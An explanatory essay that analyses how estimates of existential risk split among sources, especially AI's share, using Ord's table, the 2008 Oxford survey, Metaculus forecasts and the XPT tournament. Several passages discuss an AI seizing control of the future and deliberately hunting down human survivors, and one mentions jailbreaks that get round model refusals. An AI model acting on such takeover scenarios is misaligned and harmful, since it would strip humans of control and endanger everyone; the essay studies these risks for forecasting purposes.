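Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because somebody might design a pathogen to kill everyone. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only to the extent that this helps them spread. He attributes little of the risk to accidents in research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

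Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is mainly an allowance for something that the models leave out. He looked at models with up to about 20°C of warming and still found large habitable areas, and he knew of no mechanism by which climate change would plausibly end civilisation for good. As a precedent, he cites nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Scientists recognised this danger only in the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first nuclear weapons.

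The estimates also allow for future efforts to reduce the risks. Ord expects near misses and other warnings to make people take AI and engineered pandemics more seriously. If the world kept mostly ignoring the risks, he would put the total at about one in three. He chose the lower figure for the table because a probability normally means a best guess about what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define over a century.

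### AI's share of the total

The table lists the natural risks both separately and as a group, so a check of the total should count only the group. The natural group and the eight human-made rows then sum to 19.0%. If the sources are independent, the total is

1 − 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 17.8%.

Ord's stated total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Rounding could explain why this is lower than the 17.8% that results from treating the risks as independent, since 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The rows sum to 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3, which would round to 1 in 5. This is slight evidence that the rows are risks that can overlap, because if each row were the probability that its risk strikes first, the rows would have to add up to the total.

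Dependence between the risks could also explain the gap. Taken literally, the stated total implies an overlap of 2.3 percentage points, about twice the 1.1 points expected if the risks were independent. The overlap would be larger than under independence if, for example, poor international cooperation made AI and engineered pandemics dangerous in the same possible futures. Ord discusses dependence in an appendix on combining risks.

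The next table compares three ways to express the larger rows as shares.

| Source | Divided by stated total | Divided by sum of rows | Removal share if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| Engineered pandemics | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| All remaining rows together | 1.9% | 1.7% | about 1.5% |
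| Total | 114% | 100% | 94% |

Dividing each row's risk by the stated total gives shares that sum to 114% because the rows add up to more than that total. The excess does not show that the sources make each other worse, as sums above 100% can in epidemiology. Similarly, subtracting AI's 10% from the stated total leaves 6.7% for everything else, but the other rows combine to 8.7% if they are independent.

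The choice between 51%, 53% and 60% matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate for AI. Assuming the other rows are right, AI's removal share is 26% if that estimate is three times too high and 76% if it is three times too low.

Ord's allowance for future efforts also affects AI's removal share. Suppose the sources are independent and the total is one in three, as Ord expects under business as usual. If every source's hazard rate rose in the same proportion, AI's removal share would be 49%. If the whole increase came from AI, it would be 74%. We can't tell from the two totals alone which figure is closer to the truth.

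The scope of "unaligned AI" is also unclear. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, which he finds the most plausible danger. He also mentions deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual transfer of power to it, but the table has no separate rows for them. If the 10% excludes them, AI in the broad sense accounts for a larger share of the total risk.

### Unforeseen and other human-made risks

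Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" are permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, contamination by microbes from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. The "unforeseen" row covers human-made dangers that nobody has identified yet, and Ord puts their total risk at 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

The history of technology supports allowing for some surprises. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, and four years later he was overseeing the first nuclear reactor. But such examples cannot show whether the allowance should be 1 in 30 or 1 in 300.

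If these two catch-all rows are independent of each other and of everything else, they have a combined risk of 5.3%, and removing both would reduce the total by 26%. They also have a large effect on AI's removal share, which would be 73% without them and 31% if both were three times as high. A researcher could therefore know the exact risk from AI, pandemics and every other named source and still be very unsure of AI's share.

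There is also no obvious way to remove an unforeseen source. People can only take broad measures, such as looking for new dangers or improving institutions, and these would probably reduce the named risks too. A removal share for this row therefore has little practical meaning. Levine makes the same objection to attributable fractions when nobody can name an intervention.

### Risk factors

Ord's risk factors divide the total in another way. Great-power war, for example, might cause an existential catastrophe through nuclear weapons, but it might also lead countries to develop pathogens or to neglect the safety of AI. Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total would fall without it. If X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of the factor, its contribution is

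P(X | f at its current level) − P(X | f at its minimum).

Ord estimates that total risk would fall by about a tenth if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other in the next 100 years. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, which is about 17 times his estimate for nuclear war and more than 160 times his estimate for all natural risks.

The table already includes these 1.7 points, so adding a row for great-power war would count the same catastrophes twice. Removing nuclear war completely would lower the total risk by at most 0.1 points, so at least 1.6 points must come through other rows. Climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural risks add up to only 0.22 points. Even if great-power war accounted for all of those too, about 1.35 points would have to come from AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows.

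The contribution of great-power war also depends on which sources of risk exist. If war raises every risk in the same proportion, it contributes about 1.8 points to the 17.8% total for independent risks. Without AI, the total would be 8.7%, and war would contribute only about 0.9 points. Two risk factors can overlap in the same way, because removing one leaves less risk for the other to affect. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the contributions of risk factors do not have to sum to the total.

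Climate change appears in the table as a source of risk, but Ord thinks it matters more as a risk factor. He gives it 0.1 percentage points as a source and between 0.1 and 1 point as a factor, mainly because it strains governments and international relations. In one rough calculation, he supposes that this strain raises the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. Those two risks sum to 13.3% in the table, so removing the strain would lower that sum by about 1.2 points, slightly more than the top of his range.

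A much stronger effect on a small risk would add less to the total. Ord considers a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that would make another risk ten times as high. If the other risk is natural pandemics, at 1 in 10,000, the increase would be less than 0.005 percentage points. For this reason he doubts that double catastrophes contribute much, unless one makes the other far more likely. He told the interviewers that he could be wrong, and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much larger danger than he does.

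Ord also calls the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost any worthwhile cause, such as better education, might reduce existential risk indirectly, so people might use the idea to justify work they already wanted to do and neglect specific dangers that few others work on.

### Humanity's record of surviving natural risks

The survival of *Homo sapiens* for about 2,000 centuries is direct evidence about the total natural risk. If natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have been 37%. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 2,000 but makes one of 1% very implausible.

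Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the longer record of the genus *Homo* to argue that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. If one rejects every constant annual rate μ for which the chance of surviving T years, e^(−μT), is below 10%, the highest acceptable rate is

μ = ln 10 / T.

For two million years, the limit is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks is just below that.

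The limit covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered. It also applies to each natural danger separately, because no single danger can be more probable than all of them combined. The probability of extinction by a supervolcano, for example, must be below 1 in 8,700 a century, even though geologists have never observed such an eruption. In a single-source model, the estimate for one danger instead gives a minimum for the total risk.

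Research on a single source of risk can further lower the limit on the risk from that source. On average, an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century in 1.5 million. Astronomers believe they have found all such asteroids near the Earth's orbit, and none is on course to hit in the next 100 years. Ord therefore puts the risk for this century at least 100 times lower than the average. Comets of that size are harder to find and to deflect.

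One objection is that only survivors can examine the record, so the few lucky civilisations would see a long history of survival even if most planets with intelligent life suffered catastrophes. Ord replied that if natural risk were high, most observers would be asking the question much earlier in their species' life, and would see a shorter history. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a species needs time to become intelligent enough to ask. Ord agreed that this complicates his argument, and said that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence would challenge it.

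The record is also better evidence about extinction than about permanent collapse or dystopia, because modern civilisation is so young. It applies only if the risk has not risen over time. Humans now live on many continents and grow many crops, which makes them harder to wipe out by natural means. It is less clear whether the risk from pandemics has risen. Travel spreads disease faster than it once did, but people now have antibiotics and understand how infection works. Because human activity has changed pandemic risk so much, Ord lists even "naturally" arising pandemics among the human-made risks.

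Humanity has no comparably long record of surviving new technologies. The same 10% rule, applied to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, gives an upper limit on nuclear risk of 2.8% a year, or 94% over a century. A limit that high gives almost no support to Ord's estimate of 0.1%, which must rest on other evidence, such as studies of the effects of nuclear war. The rule can't be applied to AI more intelligent than humanity, because such AI does not yet exist.

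Even a longer record would be hard to use, because the danger from a technology can change quickly. Ord gives the example of biological tools becoming usable by a hundred times as many people. The small number of past attacks might only reflect how few people had the means. Humanity's resilience to natural disasters is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how often people would misuse a new weapon.

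### Ord's 2024 update and objections to the table

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions scenario had become unrealistic and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also pointed out that the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026 and that funding for work on nuclear peace had collapsed. He saw some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

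The changes for which Ord gave a clear direction have almost no effect on AI's share. Halving the climate estimate and doubling the nuclear one would raise the total by about 0.04 percentage points. AI and engineered pandemics make up 70% of the sum of the rows, and he reported no overall change in these risks.

Part of his reasoning about AI is also out of date. In 2024 he was somewhat reassured that language models are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions). He expected people could turn them into agents, but hoped companies or governments might limit this. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited* later pointed out that the industry was already developing agents, including a version of Anthropic's Claude that can operate a computer.

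Another commenter there disputes the nuclear estimate and puts the annual chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 5.5 in 10 billion, or roughly 1 in 18 million a century. Ord's 1 in 1,000 also includes permanent collapse, but collapse would have to be far more likely than extinction to explain the gap. A third participant replies that past wars include too few extreme cases to justify such a low number. Even if nuclear risk were zero, Ord's total would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

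Other disagreements could change the total much more. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates includes James Fodor's response to Ord, which put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. With those figures in Ord's table, the total would be 5.6%, AI's removal share would be less than 1%, and the two catch-all rows would account for about 93%. Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe. He offered his numbers to show how strongly he disagreed, and said that nobody should take them very seriously.

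*A critique of The Precipice* accepts Ord's mathematics for combining risks but questions the inputs. Its four authors argue that he relied on intuition and expert opinion, although experts often forecast badly. They know of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and nobody can test a forecaster on existential catastrophes. They disagreed about whether such estimates are better than none. They propose complementing estimates of each risk with efforts to make humanity more resilient, for example by securing food and medicine for survivors of any disaster.

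In the 2020 interview, Ord had already defended publishing numbers. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher, though he did not expect the evidence in the book to force readers to accept his estimates.

In the book, Ord also considers a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100. He argues that this is not very far from his own 1 in 10, because a modest amount of evidence could move someone from one to the other, and either figure would make AI a global priority. That is a reasonable defence of working on AI safety, but the difference greatly changes AI's removal share, which would be 51% on Ord's estimate and 9% on the sceptic's, with the other rows unchanged.

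## Forecasts that asked for both the parts and the total

Ord estimated every row of his table himself, so he could keep the rows roughly in line with his total. In three other exercises, groups of people forecast the total separately from the parts, so one can check whether the two fit. In all three, people also estimated the risk of disasters that kill many without ending humanity, so the answers show how a source's share of the risk changes with the severity of the event.

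### The Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the guesses of people who attended a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Each respondent estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median (middle) answers were as follows.

| Source | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
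| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk | – | – | 19% |

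The extinction column sums to 17.6%, close to the overall estimate of 19%, but this sum counts nuclear wars twice because they are also wars. Without the nuclear war row, the sum is 16.6%, or the combined risk is 15.6% if the remaining sources are independent. This leaves about three percentage points for risks missing from the list. Respondents suggested several, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroid impacts.

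The rows are not fully consistent with one another either. The median for nanotechnology weapons is higher than the median for all wars, although most uses of such weapons would presumably count as war. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some blanks meant zero.

AI's share of the overall risk is 26% (5% divided by 19%). The survey gives no total for disasters that kill a million people, so shares can't be calculated at that level. The individual probabilities there add up to 273%, because one century can easily contain both a large war and a large pandemic.

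### Metaculus's Ragnarök questions

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public. Tamay (2018) opened the question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* there, about a fall of that size within any five-year period. In August 2025 the combined forecast from 398 forecasters was 35%, and the site showed a range of 10% to 60%.

The question belongs to a series named Ragnarök, after the end of the world in Norse myth. The companion questions are conditional. If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to AI? A further question supposes that an AI catastrophe has occurred and asks for the chance that it kills at least 95% of people. To get the overall probability of near-extinction from AI, one multiplies the three answers:

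P(catastrophe) × P(due to AI, given a catastrophe) × P(at least 95% die, given an AI catastrophe).

The middle term is already a share, and the shares for all sources would sum to 100% if every catastrophe had exactly one cause and each history contained at most one catastrophe. One set of figures, from 2022 or later, gave 34% to AI, 30% to nuclear war, 27% to biotechnology, 21% to "other risks", 11% to natural pandemics, 6% to climate change or geoengineering, and 3% to nanotechnology. These sum to 132%, and at another date the sum was about 150%. Rescaling the first set to sum to 100% reduces AI's share from 34% to 26%.

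The newest value found for AI is 25%, from 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* in June 2026, down from 28% and 410 forecasters in August 2025. The latest figures for some other sources are older. Tamay (2021), in *Ragnarök Question Series*, added the question on "other risks", which stood at 20.6% in October 2024, when climate change or geoengineering was at 10% and natural pandemics at 9%. Nanotechnology was still at its earlier figure of 3% in December 2024. Together with AI's 25%, these make 68%, which leaves 32% for nuclear war and biotechnology. Those two totaled 57% in the set that summed to 132%, so unless forecasters have cut them almost in half, the shares still sum to more than 100%.

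The answers about severity have moved much further. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 57% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, when 230 people had answered. The figure was 22% in August 2025 and 30% the following month, with 309 forecasters. With the August values for the other two terms, the probability of near-extinction from AI is 2.2% using the 22% figure and 5.6% using the 57% figure.

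### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics up to two years ahead. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or existential risk in general. Many of the experts belonged to the same social circle. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

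Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the other participants' forecasts and scored higher for predicting them well. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the gold standard on future biological catastrophes but warns that they may still be wrong.

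In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The following medians are for the period up to 2100. Rose Hadshar reports the superforecasters' figures and those of the AI experts. The nuclear experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those of the biological risk experts from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

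| Source | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – | – |
| Sum of the rows | 7.98% | 0.47% | 23.85% | 4.56% |
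| Total, as forecast separately | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters' forecasts for individual causes add up to 88% of their total for catastrophe but only 47% of their total for extinction. The experts' forecasts add up to almost a fifth more than their total for catastrophe and about a quarter less than their total for extinction. The experts' sums leave out natural causes other than disease, but adding the superforecasters' figures for those causes would hardly change them.

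The shortfall is larger over shorter periods. The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction by 2050 from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than disease sum to 0.041%, while their forecast of the total risk is 0.3%. The sum leaves out pathogens, but adding them would not close the gap, because their forecast risk for the whole period to 2100 is only 0.012%.

### Why the parts and the total disagree

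A group's median forecasts for individual risks need not add up to its median forecast for the total, even if each forecaster's own numbers are consistent. This can happen when three people forecast three risks that can't occur together, and each worries mainly about a different one.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Second | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
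| Third | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% |

The medians of the parts sum to 3%, although every forecaster puts the total at 12%. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster gives 0% to a different one of the three risks and 5% to each of the other two, the medians sum to 15%, while every forecaster's total is 10%.

If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every risk, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians for the separate risks would add up to the median for the total. The tournament partly fit this pattern, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation between people's opinions is not evidence that the dangers themselves would occur in the same possible futures.

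In the example, the means of the parts do add up to the mean of the total, but one very high forecast can dominate a mean. This is a serious drawback when estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of a thousand. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* considers the median, the mean, the geometric mean and a method that averages odds. Of these, only the mean guarantees that the parts add up to the total.

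The numbers may also come from different groups of people. Of the 88 superforecasters who answered the tournament's original question about extinction from AI, 78 answered the follow-up survey. Hadshar reports that the median forecast was 0.38% for all 88 and 0.225% for those 78. Both medians use the original forecasts, so the absence of ten people alone lowered the median by about 40%.

The pathogen rows have a similar weakness. The institute's funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so the institute asked about catastrophe and extinction caused by pathogens in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports that 14 biological risk experts completed the first survey and only seven completed the second. The experts' columns in the table above therefore combine the views of about 30 people on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and seven on pathogens. Specialists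 may also see more danger in their own subject. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, while experts in other specific fields put it at 0.19%. General existential-risk experts put it at 0.7%, however, so expertise in the weapons can't be the whole explanation. The number of forecasters varies even more on Metaculus, where the question on AI's share had 468 in June 2026 and the one on "other risks" had 33 in October 2024.

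Two further causes can make the parts too large for the total without any error by the forecasters. One is that several catastrophes could occur before 2100. A world that suffered a nuclear war in 2040 and an engineered pandemic in 2070 would count once towards the total and once towards each of the two sources. If the sources are independent, the experts' four catastrophe figures combine to 22.1%, which is less than their sum of 23.85% but still above the experts' total of 20%. The effect could be larger on Metaculus. If the sources are independent and have constant hazard rates, the total is 35%, and the seven shares keep their relative sizes from the set that summed to 132%, then the sources' individual chances of causing at least one catastrophe sum to 118% of the total. Repeated catastrophes could account for about half of the excess over 100% if forecasters counted every catastrophe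 towards its source. Extinction happens only once, so this can't explain any of the extinction figures.

The other cause is that headings overlap when AI acts through other weapons. The tournament's nuclear questions covered deaths from "incidents involving nuclear weapons", whoever or whatever launched them, so a nuclear attack by AI would belong under both the AI and nuclear headings. Williams raises a similar doubt about a pathogen that AI releases on purpose, since forecasters might not have counted AI as a "non-state actor" in the bioweapons questions.

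Unlisted sources have the opposite effect, because they increase the total but none of the parts. The tournament's total would include climate change, nanotechnology and dangers that nobody has thought of, but its list had no row for them. For catastrophes, the superforecasters' total exceeds the sum of the parts by 1.07 percentage points, or 12% of the total. That is a plausible share for unlisted sources, and somewhat less than the 20.6% that Metaculus forecasters assigned to "other risks".

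For extinction, the gap is 0.53 points, more than the superforecasters assigned to AI. Unlisted sources are unlikely to explain all of it, because they would have to account for 1.07 points of catastrophe and 0.53 points of extinction, which means about half of the catastrophes they caused would kill nearly everyone. The superforecasters' figures imply that fewer than one in five AI catastrophes would do so. The difference between medians and means is a more plausible explanation, since a few people who each feared a different source could raise the median total without affecting the median for any one source.

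People may also be inconsistent in a way that psychologists have studied. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

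s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Under the theory, if A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the possibilities reminds people of cases that the general description doesn't mention. Sandberg and Bostrom mention this unpacking bias as a possible influence on their survey.

The Ragnarök questions are open to this effect because each one compares one named cause with everything else. In an example with seven equally likely causes, each has a support of 1. A forecaster considering AI should give the other six a combined support of 6, but might give them only 4 because the question doesn't list them. The forecaster then puts AI's share at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the same happens for every cause, the seven shares sum to 140%, even though all the forecasters answer in good faith and hold the same opinions.

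Support theory predicts that estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for a total described in general terms. This could partly explain why the experts' parts exceeded their total for catastrophe, but not why the parts fell short of the total for extinction. It might also have raised the total in the Oxford survey. Anyone who read about eight causes of death before estimating the overall risk had a detailed description of it in mind, and may have given a higher total than someone who saw only that question.

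The format of the answers can matter even more. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that in its survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect surprised the staff but that they expected a weaker one among tournament participants. If the format shifts very small probabilities proportionally more than larger ones, it will also change each technology's share of the total, because a 0.01% risk from engineered pathogens will shift more than a 1% total risk.

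### AI's share of catastrophes and of extinctions

AI's share depends on how severe the event is and on whether one divides by the forecast total or by the sum of the parts.

| Group and event | Divided by the forecast total | Divided by the sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 24% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 38% | 81% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 60% | 50% |
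| Experts, extinction | 50% | 66% |

For superforecasters, AI's share of the risk is higher for extinction than for catastrophe on either calculation. For experts, it falls from 60% to 50% if one divides by their totals and rises from 50% to 66% if one divides by the sum of the parts. The experts' published medians can therefore be used to argue that AI matters either less or more for extinction.

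The superforecasters' shares rise so much because they think a catastrophe caused by AI is far more likely than one from another source to end in extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the corresponding catastrophe figure gives a rough probability of this, though a ratio of two medians need not match any individual's view. For superforecasters, the probability is 18% for AI, 1.9% for nuclear weapons, 1.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary, suggests that AI stands out because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Several teams doubted that AI would hunt down every survivor, since it would have little reason to pursue uncontacted tribes or people in deserts or on remote islands.

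If the sources don't overlap, the change in AI's share follows from these ratios. Let the odds of AI be its share divided by the share of all other sources. Going from catastrophe to extinction multiplies the odds by

(chance that an AI catastrophe becomes an extinction) / (the same chance for other catastrophes).

For superforecasters, the multiplier is about 12, because their average for the other sources is 1.5%. For experts, it is 1.9. They put AI's chance at 25%, but their figures imply 33% for engineered pathogens, which raises their average for the other sources to 13%. The two groups therefore disagree about AI's share of extinction partly because they disagree about pathogens.

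The Oxford survey has an extreme version of the same pattern. Its median estimate was 5% both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI causing extinction. For nuclear wars, the median estimate for extinction was a tenth of the estimate for at least a billion deaths.

Metaculus forecasters attributed more of the near-extinction risk to sources other than AI. In August 2025, they thought a catastrophe from "other risks" had a 23.9% chance of killing at least 95% of people, slightly more than the 22% for AI. Multiplying these figures by the probability of each catastrophe, using the October 2024 share for "other risks", gives a 1.7% probability of near-extinction from "other risks" and 2.2% from AI. AI's share of the total would then be at most 56%, even if nuclear war, pathogens and every other named source contributed nothing. With the 30% figure from September 2025, that limit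 would be 63%.

AI's share of the risk also depends on the period. AI accounts for 1% of the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk up to 2030, 10% up to 2050 and 38% up to 2100. Many of them doubted that AI would soon be capable of causing extinction, which the share up to 2100 alone doesn't show.

These forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Astral Codex Ten compared the tournament with Metaculus, where the forecast of a catastrophe from any source rose from 30% in summer 2022 to 38% a year later, and that of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had raised their estimates in proportion, they would have put the total at about 11% and AI at about 5%, which would have raised AI's share from 24% to about 45%. But the few participants whom the institute contacted again in May 2023 mostly kept their forecasts. On Metaculus, the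 AI forecast divided by the total was 39% in 2023, while forecasters asked directly for AI's share put it at 25% in June 2026. Part of that drop may come from comparing a ratio with a direct answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

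The institute found no support in its data for preferring the experts' larger share for AI. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Much of the dispute was also about what advanced AI would do, which forecasts of benchmark scores don't test. Astral Codex Ten notes that most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and differed mainly on whether it would then cause a catastrophe. The benchmark results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for the years up to 2030 and 2050, but they are weaker evidence about the share for the whole century.

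A similar problem affects the forecasts of participants who best predicted other people's answers. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088% and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, both much lower than their groups' medians. But the expert figure comes from five people, and the measure may have favoured superforecasters because they already knew how other superforecasters think.

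Forecasters considered more than these shares when setting priorities. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one, yet they gave AI the largest amount when Hadshar's colleagues asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among risks. When they divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, their answers after the tournament put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded, given what others already spent.

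### A questionnaire that would measure shares

To measure first-cause shares, a questionnaire should have the same people divide 100% among mutually exclusive outcomes. For extinction by 2100, these could be AI acting without nuclear or biological weapons, AI acting through such weapons, people using AI to make a pathogen, a pathogen engineered without AI's help, nuclear war without AI, any other cause, and no extinction. Readers could then calculate a narrow or broad share for AI by choosing which outcomes to count, and add up all the extinction outcomes to get the total risk. For catastrophes that can happen more than once, the questions should be about the first one.

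This would not eliminate the unpacking effect. A list that splits AI into three outcomes but leaves "any other cause" whole may still inflate AI's share. The researchers could measure the effect by giving half the respondents a short list and the other half a detailed one, and by varying whether people estimate the total before or after the parts. They could compare odds with percentages in the same way.

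First causes alone do not determine removal shares, so estimating those shares requires another kind of question. Researchers could ask each forecaster for the total risk as things stand and the total risk in a world where an effective treaty prevented any AI more capable than today's until 2100, then compare the two answers.

The question has to include the treaty. If respondents were asked only to assume that nobody had built such AI by 2100, they might imagine that a nuclear war had destroyed the computer industry and give a higher risk for that reason.

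The follow-up survey came close to a question of this kind, but its wording was ambiguous. Participants assumed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070, and then estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Hadshar treats this as risk from AI, which makes it more than four times the 0.225% that the same people gave without the assumption. Read literally, the 1% is the total risk from all causes. It equals the total that superforecasters gave in the main tournament without assuming anything about AI, so on this reading the arrival of advanced AI makes no difference to the total.

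McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a method that could help forecasters account for interactions between risks. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions, arranged in simplified networks where one event changes the probability of another. A network covering several sources of risk could include whether AI makes pathogens easier to design and whether it makes nuclear war more likely. Williams also recommends forecasts that depend on particular policies, because participants in the tournament had to guess which policies governments would adopt and include that guess in a single number.

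The results should include the share of total risk that each forecaster attributes to AI. In the example with three forecasters, those shares are 83%, 8% and 8%. The median is 8% and the mean is 33%, and neither shows that one forecaster attributes most of the risk to AI.

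## Pandemics made with the help of AI

Tables of existential risk usually list AI and biotechnology separately, but someone could use AI to make a dangerous pathogen. How this affects each technology's share of the total depends on how much AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic. Researchers have tried to estimate that increase by surveying forecasters and by watching novices work in a laboratory, though nearly all of this evidence concerns disasters much smaller than extinction.

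### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if LLMs reached certain capabilities. The experts' median estimates below come from the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

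| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

There are two kinds of safeguards. AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points while leaving both technologies in place. The forecast assumes that all major economies require screening. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons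 with AI*, but one country's rules would only partly meet that assumption.

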